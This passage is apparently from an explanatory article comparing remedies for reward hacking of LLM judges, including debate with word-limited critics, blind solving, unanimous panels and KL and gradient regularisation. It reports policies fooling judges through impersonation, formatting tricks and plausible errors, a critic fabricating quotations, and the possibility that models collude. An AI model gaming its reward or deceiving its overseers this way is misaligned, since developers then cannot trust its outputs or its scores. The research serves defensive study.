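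Accuracy after the peak matters more than the extra two points. The researchers found each run's peak by checking its accuracy against an answer key throughout training, which a developer without a key can't do. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, so the developer would have had to guess when to stop. With debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there, so stopping late would have done little harm.

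To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. For a policy with accuracy a and approval rate p, it equals:

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ (p × (1 − p)))

Zhou's figures for self-grading imply that the MCC fell from 0.28 to about 0.09. The Google DeepMind judge's MCC also declined steadily when the judge worked alone, but it stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The MCC is a good measure for debate because it also falls when a judge starts rejecting correct answers, which is what a dishonest critic tries to achieve. The judge–truth gap would shrink in that case and look like an improvement.

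Without a critic, Alice learned to add commentary in which it impersonated the judge or Bob. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not use the other tricks late in training.

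Some of the stability might come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But slower training should delay the peak as well as the fall, and the debate runs reached their plateau about 40% of the way through and stayed there. This suggests that the critic made a real difference. A single-player run at the lower learning rate would test this better.

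Two players can keep a steady win rate while both improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice's progress was visible until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob's until about 25%. They found no clear sign that the players were cycling endlessly through strategies, as can happen in self-play.

### When the critic fools the judge

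In preliminary runs with no length limit on Bob's critiques, the critiques grew much longer, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Alice loses whatever she writes, she can't learn anything from the reward.

If Alice is right 75% of the time, Bob can earn at most 0.25 on average by exposing her real mistakes. He can earn more only by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that he also has the advantage of reading Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique he might choose.

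Limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, kept the game balanced. His private reasoning was still unlimited. Under these limits, his critiques pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. At 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. One drawback of the limits is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

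Telling Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. When one version of his prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same as under a prompt to make the strongest case against Alice. Kenton and colleagues discard Bob after training, so they are willing to let him lie as long as Alice's answers turn out correct, but they worry that his tricks may make the judge less accurate.

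A weaker judge makes those tricks more effective. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, even though she filled her reply with capital letters and accusations. Her accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. Early tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

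Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with more mixed results. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had nearly mastered the problem set, MATH, before training began. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. The Google DeepMind experiment used harder problems and a more capable policy, with no need to weaken it.

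Easy problems could encourage spurious criticism, because they leave few real mistakes for a critic to be rewarded for finding. However, the token limit presumably brought some mistakes back, which complicates this explanation. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the Google DeepMind critic hacked its judge too until the researchers limited its words.

Several simpler changes failed. In one, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy learned to hack the judge faster this way than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, even though both methods used the same number of judgments. The researchers think this happened because comparisons train a policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, including things other than correctness.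 The test was preliminary, but it is direct evidence against relying on self-comparison to prevent judge hacking.

Making Alice write in short numbered steps also backfired, as performance peaked lower and then declined rapidly. Debates did no better than the judge alone when the critic's weights were fixed or when draws were allowed. A critic apparently has to keep learning as the solver changes.

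The judge may limit how much any critic can help. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Bob with an answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

Training on fewer problems made the hacking start sooner. With a fifth of the data, policies trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised, while policies trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick for convincing the judge works on almost any question, but mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy might need only a few problems where a trick earns reward to start using it on others.

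### Making the judge answer first

Zhou required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing answers, and to accept only those that matched its own. A Qwen3-4B judge that was only told to solve each problem itself accepted 71.9% of a trained policy's wrong answers, and Zhou's rule cut that to 1.2%. The same rule lowered a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

In this test, the judge only regraded answers from a policy trained against the ordinary judge. Training against a commit-first judge would reward a policy for influencing the result the judge commits to, and the policy's text could do so because it is still in the judge's prompt. The test can't show whether such a policy would succeed.

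Zhou's training experiment tested blind solving, which hides the policy's answer from the judge. The judge solves the problem alone, and the policy is rewarded if the two results match. Over two rounds of training with three seeds, blind solving accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. On the same test problems, the share of wrong answers accepted by the ordinary judge rose from 65% to 89%. When Gemma was the policy and Qwen3-4B did the blind solving, about 0.5% of wrong answers were accepted in each of three seeds. Two of those seeds had led to clear judge hacking under the ordinary reward.

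The policies' accuracy didn't improve, however. On the full test set, one Gemma run fell from 19.4% to 17.7%. This may be because the format suppressed the policies' reasoning. Even rewarding Qwen3-4B directly for correct answers raised its accuracy by only about three points. These runs show that blind solving can keep a reward accurate, but they don't show how much a policy that could reason freely would learn from that reward.

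Since the blind judge never reads the policy's answer, developers could have the judge solve each problem once and reuse its solution to grade every answer. This amounts to training with an answer key written by a model. Such a key can't reward a policy for solving a problem that the model gets wrong. Zhou's judge suited this role because it solved 93% of the problems. The judge in the debate experiments failed about a third of its attempts, and Alice became better at the problems than that judge. Over a long run, a policy might also learn to reproduce the key's mistakes, and two rounds of training are too few to test this.

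Both methods need a result that a program or the judge can match, so neither works for essays. Committing first can be extended to programs, but in Zhou's test it helped only judges that could solve the tasks. A larger judge barely reduced the remaining error. The gap between the judge's approval and the hidden tests was 0.227 with 8 billion parameters and 0.225 with 14 billion.

### A panel as the reward

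Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepts an answer only if all three judges accept it. The panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers from a policy trained against Qwen alone. Zhou also used the panel as the reward during training. Over three seeds, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. By the end, the panel accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 36 points before training.

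Besides the three judges used in training, Zhou graded the results with a fourth, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It accepted 56% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 85% afterwards, so the policy had also become better at convincing a judge it was not trained against.

When a single judge from another family, Llama, trained the Qwen policy, the judge–truth gap ended at 0.40, compared with 0.61 when the policy judged itself. But the Llama judge tends to accept fewer answers, including correct ones, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the judge was harder to exploit.

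### Restricting how the policy changes

Regularisation leaves the judge alone and changes the training objective. The usual form penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise something else. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest, and its length tells how steeply the reward rises. Their objective is:

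objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The method assumes that hacks tend to be narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the answer lowers its score sharply. Suppose a judge scores a wrong answer 1, but scores the same answer 5 when it is wrapped in odd brackets. The two answers are equally good, so at least one score is wrong. If small changes to the policy's answers barely affect the reward, such pairs are rare, and the judge is less likely to be making this kind of mistake.

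Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this argument, but the proof assumes that similar answers have similar true quality, which they acknowledge is debatable for mathematics. For example, changing the final 41 to 31 in the picture problem alters one digit but makes a right answer wrong.

In practice, each update takes two gradients. The first, g₁, is measured at the current weights. The software then shifts the weights by a small step, ε, in the direction that makes the policy slightly worse, measures a second gradient, g₂, with the same answers, and combines the two:

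update = g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) ÷ ε

On GSM8K, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂. Each update follows the slope at a slightly worse point nearby instead of the slope at the policy's current position.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the policies got undeservedly high scores by using excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

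| Reward | Policy | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Marking program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Marking program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but even with it, policies trained on the judge fell short of those trained with the marking program. The KL penalty was less consistent. It helped the bigger policy a lot, but the smaller one gained only 3.5 points, which is within the variation between seeds. With the marking program as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points, because it held back real learning too.

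These accuracies partly measure whether the policy followed the required answer format. Wang found that a Qwen2.5 policy of the same size could solve 33% of such problems before training, so the starting score of 3.0% probably reflects answers in the wrong format. The collapse to 1.9% may also partly reflect solutions that the marking program couldn't read because of the stray tags. The comparison also slightly favours gradient regularisation, since Ackermann and colleagues gave it a higher learning rate that suited it and didn't tune the KL penalty for these problems.

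Gradient regularisation adds little to training time. In one set-up, computing the second gradient lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew larger as hacking began, which might warn developers of hacking without an answer key. The warning would fail for a hack on a broad, flat peak in the reward, where the gradient is small, and regularisation could even steer the policy towards such a hack. They didn't see this happen, but their judge's main weakness was formatting. Zhou's plausible arithmetic errors convinced several judges, so those errors may not depend on such narrow details.

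### Why results for the KL penalty differ

Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty on open-ended instructions, where the policies still hacked a judge that scored answers immediately. Ackermann and colleagues did find a benefit on general instructions, so the type of task can't fully explain the disagreement. A tuned KL penalty raised their 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%, and gradient regularisation raised it to 59.2%. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these results, and the reward model had also learned its preferences.

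Differences in how long the policies trained and when they were measured may explain more. Ackermann and colleagues ran these experiments for 500 or 1,000 steps and used the win rate to choose where to stop. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and saw severe hacking by the end. A penalty that only delays hacking would look useful in Ackermann's experiments but not in Liu's.

A calculation suggests that a weak penalty only delays exploitation of the judge. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective has odds of using an exploit that are exp(Δ ÷ β) times the starting policy's, where Δ is the extra reward from the exploit and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.05, as on GSM8K, and Δ at 1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. An exploit that the starting policy used once in a million answers would end up in more than 99% of them. Training may take a very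 long time to get that far. A much larger β would prevent this outcome, but would also prevent most useful learning.

The judges' weaknesses also differed. On GSM8K, the judge had the correct answer, so the policy could exploit it only with text that the starting model would almost never write, which the KL penalty strongly discourages. Liu and colleagues' judges had no correct answer, and a policy may have been able to exploit them with more ordinary writing, which the penalty barely discourages. Blocking one exploit can also encourage another. In the experiment on answers copied from their sources, a KL penalty kept the amount of copying near its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as many questions as before.

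Ackermann and colleagues got better results in some tests by periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the current policy. On a summarising task scored by a stronger reward model, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed strength of the ordinary penalty did as well. On general instructions, resets were about as good as the ordinary penalty for the two smaller policies and worse for the largest.

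### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | Extra cost | Training tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with word limits | The judge can usually tell real criticism from bluffing | A critique for each answer, and slower training | Competition mathematics | Higher accuracy, which held as training continued |
| Blind solving | The judge can solve the task, and answers can be matched | One solution per problem | Grade-school mathematics, two rounds | Almost no false acceptances, but no gain in accuracy |
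| Committing first | The same, and the policy can't sway the judge's own answer | One solution for each verdict | None | Far fewer false acceptances when regrading fixed answers |
| Unanimous panel | The judges make different mistakes | Several verdicts per answer | Grade-school mathematics, two rounds | The policy learned to fool all the judges |
| KL penalty | Exploits are unlike what the starting policy writes | Slower learning | Grade-school mathematics and general instructions | Helped in some runs, but didn't stop hacking in the longest |
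| Gradient regularisation | Exploits sit on narrow peaks of the reward | About 1% more time per step | Grade-school mathematics and general instructions | Less hacking, but lower accuracy than with exact marking |

The results don't support a ranking of the remedies, because no two studies used the same policy, judge and problems. Debate has the best evidence that it keeps working as training continues, but only for one model family and one kind of problem. It is also the only remedy here that researchers tested with a policy that had clearly become more capable than the judge. Blind solving has the lowest error rate, but it depends on a judge that is good at the task. When developers have such a judge, blind solving is simpler than debate and gives the policy no way to persuade the judge.

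Debate also assumes that both players try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting with models that don't yet do this. In their own mild stress test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's verdicts soon taught the model to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic.

Blind solving can't be used for essays or research plans, and debate hasn't been tested on them in a comparable way. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive but unsound arguments when there is no definite answer to check them against. Gradient regularisation can be applied to any task, but its gains on general instructions were measured in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, whose preferences were also used to train the reward model.
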